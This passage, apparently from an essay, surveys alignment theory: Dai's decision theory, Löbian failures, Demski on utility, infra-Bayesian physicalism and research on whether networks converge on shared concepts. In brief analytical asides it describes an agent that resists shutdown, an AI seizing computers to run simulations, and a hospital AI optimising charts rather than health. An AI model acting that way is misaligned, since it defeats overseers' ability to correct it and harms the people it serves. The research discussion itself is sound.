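Dai's theory also leaves the difficulty with world-directed goals in place. Someone has to decide which program, or which weighted list of programs, stands for our universe, as QACI attempts with its prior over worlds. They must also decide which steps in its history count as diamonds or as a person being healthy. Dai calls faithfully translating people's preferences into this form a major open problem. One commenter on the post explained why programmers can't simply enter them. An engineer can give a computer a building plan and the laws of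 mechanics, and it will predict what happens to the building. People use their preferences all the time but can't write them out this way. The dispute therefore becomes one about which mathematical structure is our universe and what in it matters.

### An agent that talks itself into taking five dollars

Choosing an output by working out its logical consequences can also go wrong, as *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows with two short programs, an agent and a universe. The agent returns 5 or 10, and the universe returns the same number, which is how many dollars the agent receives. The agent searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I return 5, I get x, and if I return 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

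Given enough time, this agent takes the five dollars, although it looks certain to take the ten. Let Q be the statement "if I return 5, I get 5, and if I return 10, I get 0". If the agent proved Q, it would return 5. The first half of Q would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of Q would make Q true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if Q is provable, then Q is true" can also prove Q. The agent therefore finds a proof of Q and returns 5.

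Dai avoids the question by assuming a "mathematical intuition" that gives sensible probabilities for what would follow from each output. Nobody has a full account of how this intuition would work, and Demski and Garrabrant list combining Dai's theory with uncertainty about logic as an open problem. This problem affects any AI that reasons about itself as part of a larger program, including one whose only goal is to return a proof.

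### The argument about "platonic computation"

In September 2009, Dai and Nesov argued over whether such theories need abstract computations at all, under a post about Newcomb's problem titled *Decision theory*. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take box B alone or take box A as well, and Omega has put a million dollars in B only if it predicted that the agent would take B alone. An agent that considers only the physical effects of its action takes both boxes, because its action can't physically change what is already in B. The post describes another agent that sees itself as choosing the output of a "Platonic mathematical computation". Omega's prediction depends on the same output, so this agent takes only B and gets the million.

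Nesov wrote that "platonic computation" had started to sound to him like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Dai answered that his theory used the concept and seemed to work, at least on simple problems. When somebody suggested defining a computation as the input to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, Nesov asked where this machine was, if it ran both in your head and in Omega's. Dai asked what "where" could mean for a mathematical abstraction.

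Nesov thought that all the mathematics anyone has observed happened somewhere, such as in a mathematician's head. He regarded the striking agreement among the results as one more regularity in the world, and thought a hidden realm of mathematical truths wouldn't explain it. Dai replied that there is no second realm if mathematics is all there is. He considered the phrase "physical world" meaningless, and asked why a pattern of moving particles could be conscious if the same pattern as a mathematical object could not.

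Nesov's best argument compared the processes to plants. If two plants look alike, we can compare them directly without having to call them instances of a Platonic plant. He thought we could likewise compare the process in your head with the one in Omega's. Dai found this much clearer and had no objections, but he thought they had been using the phrase for different things. Nesov meant the complete relation between a program's inputs and outputs, whereas Dai and others meant the abstract calculation a brain carries out, as opposed to the movements of its particles.

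Nothing in the exchange suggests that they would have programmed an AI differently, so their disagreement resembles the one between platonists and nominalists about chess. But Nesov also pointed out that sometimes nobody can establish whether two programs always give the same outputs. This matters in practice because Dai's AI has to find everything in the universe-program that is tied to its own output, and it may be unable to tell whether another machine's calculation is one of those things.

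### If every mathematical structure exists

The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically, and he calls the collection of these structures the Level IV multiverse. If he is right, it makes no sense to want a universe full of diamond to exist, because it already does. An agent also couldn't abolish a universe full of suffering if nothing in that universe depends on what the agent does. An AI in such a multiverse would need preferences over all of mathematics, and Dai suggests expressing them as a utility function on statements of set theory. The AI would then optimise the parts of mathematics that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about.

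The hypothesis also changes what the weights on the programs mean. Suppose drug A cures malaria in P1 and drug B cures it in P2, and an AI with the same input X appears in both. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the AI chooses drug A. Normally we would say it is 70% sure that P1 is the real world. If both worlds exist, no single one is the real world, and the AI's output takes effect in both. The weights then represent an ethical judgment about how much the patients in P1 count compared to those in P2. The AI makes the same choice, but we can no longer justify the weights by saying that P1 is more likely to exist.

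Dai recommends the Level IV multiverse as the default setting for decision theory, because we can't rule it out and may care about mathematical structures directly. The first reason supports giving the idea some weight, but it is a weak basis for a default. The proposal also makes the designers' job harder because, as Dai acknowledges, it requires general solutions to both open problems: handling uncertainty in every area of mathematics, and translating vague human preferences into exact ones over mathematical structures.

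### Utility without worlds

The idea that a goal must rank complete worlds is open to question. Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) criticises a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, each possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, utility is a function that gives every world a number, and a computer can calculate that function to any desired accuracy. Demski admits that he may be attacking a straw man, since he had rarely seen anyone defend the whole view, but he thinks many people assume much of it.

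If a utility function is defined over worlds made of quarks, and a person cares about beauty, their utility function must be able to detect beauty from quarks. This view also implies that someone who knew all the physical facts could not be uncertain about what is good. Demski prefers to start with the agent, who thinks about tables as well as quarks and infers both from experience.

His objection to the third part uses a button that you can press on any day. Your utility is 10 if you ever press it and −10 if you never do. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 0 for each day without a press and a 1 for the day you press. A program can read the string until it finds a 1 and return 10. But if every digit is 0, the program never finishes. If it stops after a thousand zeros and returns −10, it will be wrong about the world in which you press the button on day 1,001. So no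 program can compute this utility function, although the preference is easy to understand.

Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their framework, an agent gives a probability and a utility directly to propositions, such as "John Smith will walk again". If X and Y can't both be true, and at least one of them has a probability above zero, their utilities must satisfy

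U(X or Y) = [P(X) · U(X) + P(Y) · U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

Suppose you assign a probability of 30% and a utility of 10 to John Smith walking without pain, and a probability of 10% and a utility of 6 to his walking with pain. "John Smith will walk again" must then have a utility of (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 6) / 0.4 = 9. You can divide these possibilities further. If walking without pain by spring has a probability of 20% and a utility of 11, then walking without pain only later has a probability of 10% and must have a utility of 8, so that their probability-weighted average is 10. Bolker's axioms assume that this division can go on forever, so you never reach a complete description of the world, and you don't need one to assign utilities.

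The button is easier to handle this way because you can calculate each expected utility without reading an endless string. Suppose you assign probability 1/4 to pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, and 1/2 to never pressing it. The expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two. Pressing the button is worth 10, so you would press it immediately.

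A reviewer of the post wasn't convinced that this solves the general problem. Suppose a random program is chosen at the start, and the button gets pressed on day n if that program stops after n steps. Simulating any number of days is easy, but no program can calculate the probability that the button ever gets pressed, because that is the probability that a random program ever stops. The reviewer also doubted that we need utility functions that can't be computed, since researchers don't yet fully understand the ones that can.

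Demski's preferred version uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. The agent may update its expectations in any way that doesn't let a simple betting strategy exploit it. He acknowledges that if delay brings some benefit, the agent might put off pressing the button forever while still believing it will eventually do so. He considers this a problem for alignment, and it shows that coherent expectations aren't necessarily correct.

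The framework does help when an AI changes its ontology. Suppose an AI gives "this stone is diamond" a utility of 1 and its denial 0, and then learns quantum field theory. It can consider a new proposition F, that the fields in the stone have a certain pattern. If it thinks a stone with this pattern has a 0.8 probability of being diamond, the averaging rule gives F a utility of 0.8. The old goal still has its input, because "this stone is diamond" is still one of the propositions the AI thinks about. An ordinary belief about which patterns are diamonds replaces de Blanc's map between models.

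But the averaging rule doesn't explain where that belief comes from or show whether it is right. The same reviewer agreed that the ontology problem is real but saw only a hint of a solution in Demski's approach, because it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how observations should change their utilities. In the hospital example, an AI can assign different utilities to separate propositions about John Smith's health and about what his chart says, but its designers still have to know which proposition is about his health. Under Demski's approach, designers therefore don't have to identify which mathematical structure is ours, but they do have to determine what the AI's propositions refer to.

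It doesn't refute utility functions either. Anyone with probabilities and a utility function over worlds can calculate the expected utility of any proposition with a positive probability, and the results will obey the averaging rule. Demski later wrote that he had combined three separate points into a "false dichotomy for illustration", and that Jeffrey seems to have had most of these insights decades earlier.

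### Which computations does the universe run?

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) keeps a function over outcomes but changes what the outcomes are. It begins with an objection to agents like AIXI, which stand outside the world and exchange signals with it. The laws of physics don't include any agent's camera, so such an agent also needs "bridge rules" that translate, say, a quantum wavefunction into pixels. These rules may take longer to describe than the physics. The agent may also seriously consider that different laws of nature will apply once all the pixels go black, because that condition is simple to state in terms of pixels. Kosoy and Appel object that throwing a towel on the camera shouldn't affect which laws the agent expects to hold.

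In her review of Wentworth's post, Kosoy proposed a map ι from physical states to things people value. This map is also a bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel warn that such a map invites hypotheses like "if all the paperclips are red, a constant of nature doubles". They therefore define value in terms of computations, not physical states. In their theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about what every program in some set would return and what state the physical universe is in. Hypotheses can use completely different physics, but the set of programs stays the same.

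A procedure called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running. Kosoy explains the test in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. You compare how the universe would look if a program returned 0 with how it would look if the program returned 1. If there is no difference, you have no reason to think the universe is running the program. If the two cases have no physical state in common, the universe must be running it.

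For example, suppose a machine is built to do a long calculation whose answer is 0 or 1. If it works, it turns on a red lamp for 0 or a green lamp for 1, but there is a 40% chance that it is broken and both lamps stay dark.

| What you see | Probability if the program returns 0 | Probability if it returns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Red lamp | 0.6 | 0 |
| Green lamp | 0 | 0.6 |
| No light | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two columns overlap by 0.4, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.6. The test requires the agent to have Knightian uncertainty about what the program returns, which means the agent considers a range of probabilities and judges each plan by the worst case in that range. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to this way of reasoning.

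An agent can find itself in the universe the same way. Suppose the agent wants to check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers its own program with a red room as the input. If the universe described by the hypothesis would look different depending on whether this program raises the left or the right hand, that universe is running the program on that input, so the hypothesis predicts the red room without any rule about cameras.

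Kosoy and Appel's agent has a loss function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed, so lower is better. The loss depends on which programs the universe runs and what they return. To build a diamond maximiser, designers choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond, such as non-relativistic quantum mechanics. A history with a lot of diamond in it counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. If the AI later adopts quantum field theory, it only has to ask whether the new physics runs the old computation. Its goal survives the change of model, and the designers never have to know what the universe is made of at bottom. (Kosoy and Appel don't yet know how to extend this to theories of physics that involve chance.)

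Of the three theories, this one gives the most complete answer to the problem of changing ontologies, but its agent doesn't distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. In the interview, Kosoy says that a paperclip maximiser of this kind would want the universe to run a simulation of a world with lots of paperclips. Her interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked about a quantum universe containing a simulated classical one, and a classical universe containing a simulated quantum one. She agreed that the loss function can't really distinguish them.

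Kosoy thinks people may find this objectionable or liberating, because it would no longer matter whether we live in a simulation. The view is easier to accept for people than for diamonds, since a simulated person might really be happy but nobody can wear a simulated ring. Whether the AI would make real diamonds or simulated ones probably depends on which takes fewer resources. Simulating the quantum behaviour of every atom in a diamond would take far more resources than making a real one. But if the designers define diamond in a cruder theory, a simulation could take fewer, and the AI would have a reason to take over computers.

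### Why the agent can't want anything to stop

The theory also restricts what an agent can want. A more detailed description of the universe might always show more programs running. Kosoy's example is that something smaller than quantum fields might encode many suffering people. The agent can therefore be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Because it prepares for the worst case, it must prefer more programs to run or be indifferent, a restriction called the monotonicity principle.

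Suppose an agent minimizes its worst-case loss, and has a loss of 10 if the universe runs a simulation of torture. It can smash the only known computer running one, which adds a loss of 1. The torture may still be running at some hidden level, so smashing the computer has a worst-case loss of 11, compared with 10 for doing nothing, and the agent leaves the computer alone. Now suppose the agent instead has a loss of 10 unless the universe runs a simulation of a happy life, and can build a computer to run one at a loss of 1. Building it guarantees that the happy life exists, so the loss is 1, compared with a worst case of 10 for doing nothing, and the agent builds it. In both cases, the agent plans for the worst possibility, which is that the hidden levels contain torture and no happy lives.

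For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, the principle implies that its death is the worst thing that can happen and that extra copies of it can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this would make such an AI harder to shut down. They also recognise that people seem to have preferences the principle forbids, since we can imagine worlds so bad that it would be better if they didn't exist.

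They suggest several replies and find it most plausible that people aren't perfect physicalists. The formalism may also be wrong, but the simple fix they consider would spoil how it handles more detailed descriptions of the same world. Or an agent may never be sure that there is no afterlife, so it ranks dying above the worst case. Their last option is to accept the principle and its odd consequences.

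Kosoy and Appel argue that an AI with this restriction might still serve people fairly well. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, but they say that something must already have gone terribly wrong if those are the only options. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and others terrible. They think it would usually have no incentive to do this, but an AI that tries to satisfy both Alice and Bob might build a world for each, and Alice's world could contain things that Bob considers atrocities.

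This seems too reassuring, because people care a lot about preventing suffering, and an AI that can't want any suffering to stop lacks something basic. In a comment about a year after the post, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. She wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion, but she still considered the theory her best guess.

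Even without this restriction, the theory wouldn't make a goal about the world purely mathematical. A program's output is a mathematical fact, but whether the universe runs the program depends on physical events. A laboratory can start or stop a computer without changing any program's output. Kosoy and Appel therefore describe a world-directed goal in mathematical terms and offer a test for whether the world satisfies it. They also ask whether the test's result is objective, since it depends on a hypothesis about both mathematics and physics. This matters for alignment because a person and an AI with the same loss function could pursue different things if they disagreed about which computations are running.

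The theory doesn't require anyone to decide which mathematical structure is ours, since very different physics can run the same computation. But designers still have to say which computations matter. They can choose a theory of physics for a goal about diamonds. For a goal about people, Kosoy and Appel imagine a loss function based on a "theory of people" implicit in our brains, but nobody has written that theory down.

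## Do different learning systems arrive at the same concepts?

Designers might not need to write down Kosoy and Appel's "theory of people" if an AI formed the same concepts as people do by learning about the world. They could then name a concept such as "person" or "diamond" and rely on the name referring to the same thing for the AI as for them, which would remove much of the pointers problem.

Wentworth, who described that problem, also proposed a reason for optimism in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). Wentworth starts from the observation that little of a system's detail matters far away from it. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict nearly everything it does to objects across the room. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most of the physical world can be summarised this briefly, human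 concepts are mostly such summaries, and a wide range of learning systems will find approximately the same ones. Wentworth adds that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work the way it does.

The success of science is good evidence that useful summaries exist, but weaker evidence that each part of the world has only one. A reader of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique abstraction hypothesis". He thought only the unique version would make alignment much easier, and that the existence of competing scientific schools is evidence against it. He was still optimistic, because an AI might learn so many useful abstractions that ours would be among them, and people might then be able to identify them.

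*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's research, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from a particular mathematical account of what those abstractions are. Either could be true without the other. For example, a language model and a chess player agree on how a bishop may move because the model learned it from people, and they would still agree if the mathematical account were wrong.

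### A coin flipped a thousand times

In the latest version of that account, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation: once you know the variable, one part of the system tells you nothing more about the other parts. The second is redundancy: you can work out the variable from any one part alone. For a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ, the conditions are

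P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0

H stands for entropy, the average remaining uncertainty, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit before you look at the result.

Suppose somebody flips a coin with a bias of 0.6 towards heads 1,000 times, and the parts are the first 500 flips and the last 500. If you don't know the bias and see 310 heads in the first half, you should expect about 310 in the second. If you know the bias, you should expect 300, whatever happened in the first half. The bias therefore meets the mediation condition exactly. You can also estimate the bias from either half, with a typical error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 0.02. The two estimates will nearly agree, so the bias is approximately redundant and therefore approximately natural.

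If we treated each flip as a separate part, the bias would fail the redundancy condition, because a single flip gives almost no information about it. Even 500 flips allow only approximate recovery, since they can't determine every decimal place of the bias. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth makes it easier to recover, although the estimates from the two halves would still round to different tenths about one time in five if every bias were equally likely. Rounding also weakens mediation, because the halves still share some information about where the bias lies within its tenth.

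Wentworth and Lorell's other examples include the temperature of a gas. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and apart from their shared temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are unrelated. But many systems have no natural latent. The heights of two brothers are correlated because of shared genes and upbringing, yet you can't work out those shared causes from one brother's height.

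### When does one agent's concept fit into another's?

The definition is meant to support a theorem about translating between two reasoners' concepts. Alice and Bob are ideal reasoners who could stand for a person and an AI. They divide their observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to what they will observe. Their latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B, may be completely different, but each must satisfy the mediation condition by explaining all of the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

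If Alice can recover her variable from either part, both parts carry that information. Bob's variable explains everything the parts have in common, so it must carry the information too. For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable. This explains the dependence between the parts, because once you know X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's variable can be a function of X₁ only if she can recover it from X₁ alone. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so her variable must be redundant, meaning that she can recover it from either part.

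The theorem still holds roughly when the conditions do. The uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable when you know Bob's satisfies

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where ε_med measures the dependence that Bob's variable leaves unexplained, and ε_red is the uncertainty about Alice's variable given only one part. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, the two parts are batches of 1,000 flips. Let Bob's variable be the exact bias, and Alice's be whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Bob's variable explains all the dependence, so ε_med is 0. If every bias is equally likely, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. Knowing the bias therefore settles Alice's variable to within about 0.12 bits. (Her variable is redundant but doesn't explain the dependence, so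 it isn't natural. The bound needs only its redundancy.)

If both variables are natural, each determines the other. This would resolve the tie in de Blanc's sealed room, where an agent could not tell which state of its new model meant the lamp was on. If light from the lamp reached two windows and both models predicted that light, the lamp's state would be a natural latent over the two views, and any model that explained why the views matched would have to contain it.

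This theorem is an advance on hoping that concepts will match, but it guarantees less than it may seem to. It doesn't guarantee that Bob's variable is easy to translate. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, so translating the product into the primes would qualify as perfect under the theorem, even though nobody knows a fast way to do it. Bob's variable may also contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't. Nobody has shown that health or fairness is a natural latent over any particular parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would still have the hard task of working out which words refer to which natural latents.

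### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell consider it the default in practice that different learning systems converge on the same concepts. Among their evidence, they cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, including networks that process only images and networks that process only text.

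A network encodes each input as a vector, a list of numbers that we can picture as a point in space. Two networks' vectors aren't directly comparable, because they may have different lengths and nothing makes the seventh number in one correspond to the seventh in the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compare which inputs each network places close together. For each input, they list its k nearest neighbours according to each network and count the overlap:

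score = average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

They first applied this to 78 vision models. Models that did well on more of a standard set of visual tasks resembled one another more closely than weak models did. To compare vision with language, they used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they compared the pictures a vision model placed nearest to it with the captions a language model placed nearest to its caption. More capable language models matched vision models more closely, in a roughly linear relationship.

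The effect was modest. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance. The highest score was 0.16, so on average those two models shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap from a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different neural networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which should keep large networks from learning needlessly complicated ones.

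A mathematical example shows what they might converge on. Imagine a world made up of separate events, and a network that learns to recognise which observations occur close together. For a common family of training methods, the ideal network gives a pair of observations a similarity of

ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

plus a constant. This quantity, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If rain and umbrellas each appear 10% of the time and appear together 5% of the time, it is ln(0.05 / 0.01), or about 1.61. A network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences would both arrive at 1.61, provided that each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same one.

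Real pictures and sentences don't meet that condition. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to show in a photograph. They found that more detailed captions raised the agreement, as one would expect if missing information were part of the problem.

The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, training data are the shadows and the events that produce them are the real things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks' vectors align, but rejects this explanation. It argues that representations can't converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution isn't a representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports no consensus on what the "Platonic object" is.

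Similarities between trained networks don't bear on whether mathematical objects exist. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes independently because light behaves the same way for both, and we can explain this without an abstract form of the eye that exists outside space and time. A nominalist can likewise explain similar networks by the physical world they share, their similar data and their similar training methods.

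### Translation without a dictionary

If two networks arrange texts in nearly the same shape, it should be possible to match their vectors using only that shape, without knowing which vectors come from the same text. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a system that does this by translating one model's text embeddings, vectors that each encode a whole passage, into another's. It trains on a million vectors from each model, with the two sets computed from different texts. Training rewards translations that a separate network can't distinguish from the target model's real vectors, that return the original vector when translated back, and that keep similar passages similar.

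Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec in all 20 directions of translation between five models. For each translated vector, they checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates came from the same text, and it did for 82% to 100% of the vectors, depending on the pair. Six of these results are less impressive because they involve three models that share the same underlying design, and their untranslated vectors already matched correctly at least 99% of the time. In the other 14 directions, untranslated vectors almost never matched, but vec2vec succeeded at least 82% of the time.

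The vec2vec result is the best evidence here that different networks' vectors share a shape. Putnam's exchange of cats and dogs worked because he was free to reinterpret every relation along with the words. Vec2vec keeps the similarity relation fixed, so a translation that exchanged texts about cats with texts about dogs would usually disturb their similarities to texts about kennels, mice and leads. But the match connects one network's vectors to another's, and doesn't by itself connect either network's vectors to cats.

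Jha and colleagues trained the translators on search engine questions and Wikipedia passages. On medical records, accuracy for most pairs fell to between 1% and 60%. The method is also unstable, so they had to choose the best of several training runs. They claim a universal shape only for networks trained on the same type of data with the same objective.

### How much of the agreement is real?

Comparisons between vision and language are more contested. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some measures give unrelated vectors a positive score that rises with the number of entries in the vectors. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two 12-layer networks have 144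 chances of a lucky match and two 60-layer networks have 3,600.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that pictures and captions no longer belong together, and repeating the whole procedure many times. This gives a threshold τ that unrelated networks would rarely exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

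or zero if the observed score is below τ. If a raw score of 0.50 has a threshold of 0.40, for example, only 0.17 remains.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One popular measure, centered kernel alignment, compares all the pairwise similarities at once. Its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For another measure, the overlap of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and say it refines the Platonic one without refuting it.

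In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question even the agreement about neighbours. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, a vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two models give different but sensible answers. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that processed the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable only when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection.

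Koepke and colleagues also tested whether fuller descriptions would close the gap, using captions of up to 500 words. Agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100–250 words. Measured by the ordering of all similarities, it reached only 51–58% of the level between two vision models. They conclude that vision and language share broad categories but organise the details differently. However, agreement reached 77–85% of the level between vision models when they compared only pictures from the same category, which complicates their conclusion because details should matter most there.

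*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall from 0.135 to 0.008 at least partly to the larger number of pictures. Two models are much less likely to pick the same ten nearest neighbours from 15 million pictures than from a thousand. In the paper's own test, increasing the collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures reduced the typical overlap between vision and language models from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points hardly changed. So the harder test does reveal a difference between vision and language, but the low score doesn't mean that the agreement found in smaller collections was an illusion.

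Researchers also dispute whether the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connects all the inputs in each network with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every point. More capable models share more of these links, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. When the lengths of the shared links must also match, agreement weakens and the trend flattens. The paper concludes that networks converge on which items are related, both nearby and across the whole collection, but much less on how far apart those items are.

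Shi and colleagues show that the tree is a poor test of the wider structure. It always links each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The remaining shared links were more common than chance would predict in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that larger models shared more of them.

Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for chance can itself mislead. The threshold tends to follow the layers with the highest chance similarity, and this can rise with model size faster than the observed score does. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and agreement with vision models from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, larger models still agreed better after correction in all four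 families tested. They therefore say that global convergence "remains open".

Clipping extreme values in the vectors, a seemingly minor step in Huh and colleagues' procedure, had an even larger effect. With clipping, Shi and colleagues found that kernel alignment and neighbour overlap both rose with model size in one family, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84 at the middle layers. Without it, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. The trend reversed even for neighbour overlap, which Gröger and colleagues found robust, so we should be less confident in any claim that rests on one way of preparing the vectors.

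The trend may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 language models, including recent ones, with the same vision model. On the kinds of language tests that Huh and colleagues had used, the old trend partly continued. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the stronger recent models no longer agreed better with the vision model. Using only one vision model weakens this evidence against convergence, because that model may itself limit the agreement.

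### Why might two networks disagree about distances?

Two networks can learn the same thing from the same data and still arrange it differently. Shi and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear autoencoder, a simple network whose first half compresses its input and whose second half reconstructs it. If the first half stretches the compressed vectors in one direction, the second half can undo the stretching, and the reconstruction is equally good. Plain training doesn't favor any particular amount of stretching, so the result depends on the random starting point. In their experiments, none of the 48 pairs of independent runs met the standard for agreement on distances, no matter how much data they used. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the runs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples.

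Different training objectives can have a similar effect. In another simple model, Shi and colleagues prove that two common training methods eventually produce the same ordering of which pairs of inputs are closer, but never the same relative distances. These are small models, and several of the predictions failed when the researchers tested ordinary image networks. Still, the models show that more data won't always produce convergence, because a network's arrangement of its inputs depends partly on how people trained it.

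Disagreement about distances may not matter much for natural abstraction. A person and an AI could both recognise diamonds without agreeing on whether a diamond is twice or three times as similar to a ruby as to a pebble. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't depend on distances either, because it requires only that one variable be a function of the other, and a stretched copy of a variable still determines the original.

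### From similar geometry to the same concept

Wentworth's hypothesis concerns human concepts, but most of these studies compare one network with another. Huh and colleagues describe some comparisons with people. Language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people perceive them, and so does a simple analysis of which colours occur together in photographs. Huh and colleagues also cite findings that people and networks often agree on which images look alike, and that activity in networks resembles activity in brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if networks and brains approach the same representation, whatever makes networks more alike should also make them more like brains.

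Networks may share concepts with people because they learned from people, and not because the world has only one good set of summaries. The networks are trained on sentences people wrote and photographs people chose to take, mostly of things at a human scale. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, since researchers often try to build systems that reason like humans. An AI developed differently might not share human concepts. That possibility matters most for an AI that goes beyond human science, where a goal's concepts are most likely to fail. A network trained mainly on signals that people can't perceive would test Wentworth's hypothesis better than another network trained on the internet.

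The agreement also varies from image to image. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) selected images that different vision models represent in similar ways. On these images, agreement between vision and language models was up to twice as high as on a random selection. A designer therefore couldn't tell from a high average whether different systems share the particular concept used in a goal.

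Even if two networks' geometry matched perfectly, their concepts could differ. Suppose both networks place photographs of diamonds, cubic zirconia and glass in exactly the same positions. One may treat only the diamonds as diamonds, while the other includes the zirconia. Geometry affects which boundaries are easy to draw, but doesn't determine which one a system uses. Researchers need a further assumption to infer concepts from positions. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) explains that one family of methods assumes sparsity, meaning that each input involves only a few of the many underlying concepts.

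Once we have found a concept, we also need to work out what it refers to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state occurs when a network sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night. The state might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow in the dark". The paper argues that measures of how representations vary together can't be used to tell which is true, and recommends studying what systems do with their representations.

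The hospital AI has the same problem if every chart in its records is accurate. A doctor's concept of health and the AI's concept of a good chart would then arrange the patients identically, so any measure based on neighbours or distances would show perfect agreement. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem couldn't distinguish the two concepts either, because each variable would be a function of the other. The difference appears only when a patient is ill but has a clean chart. A doctor who discovers the mistake examines the patient, but comparing accurate records can't show whether the AI would do the same.

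## Can a learned concept serve as an AI's objective?

To tell a doctor's concept of health from the hospital AI's concept of a good chart, somebody has to give the AI an ill patient with a clean chart and see how it responds. It also helps to look inside, because a concept in a network has a concrete mathematical form. When a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in these activations, and a program can measure how far an input's activations point that way:

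reading = w · h + b

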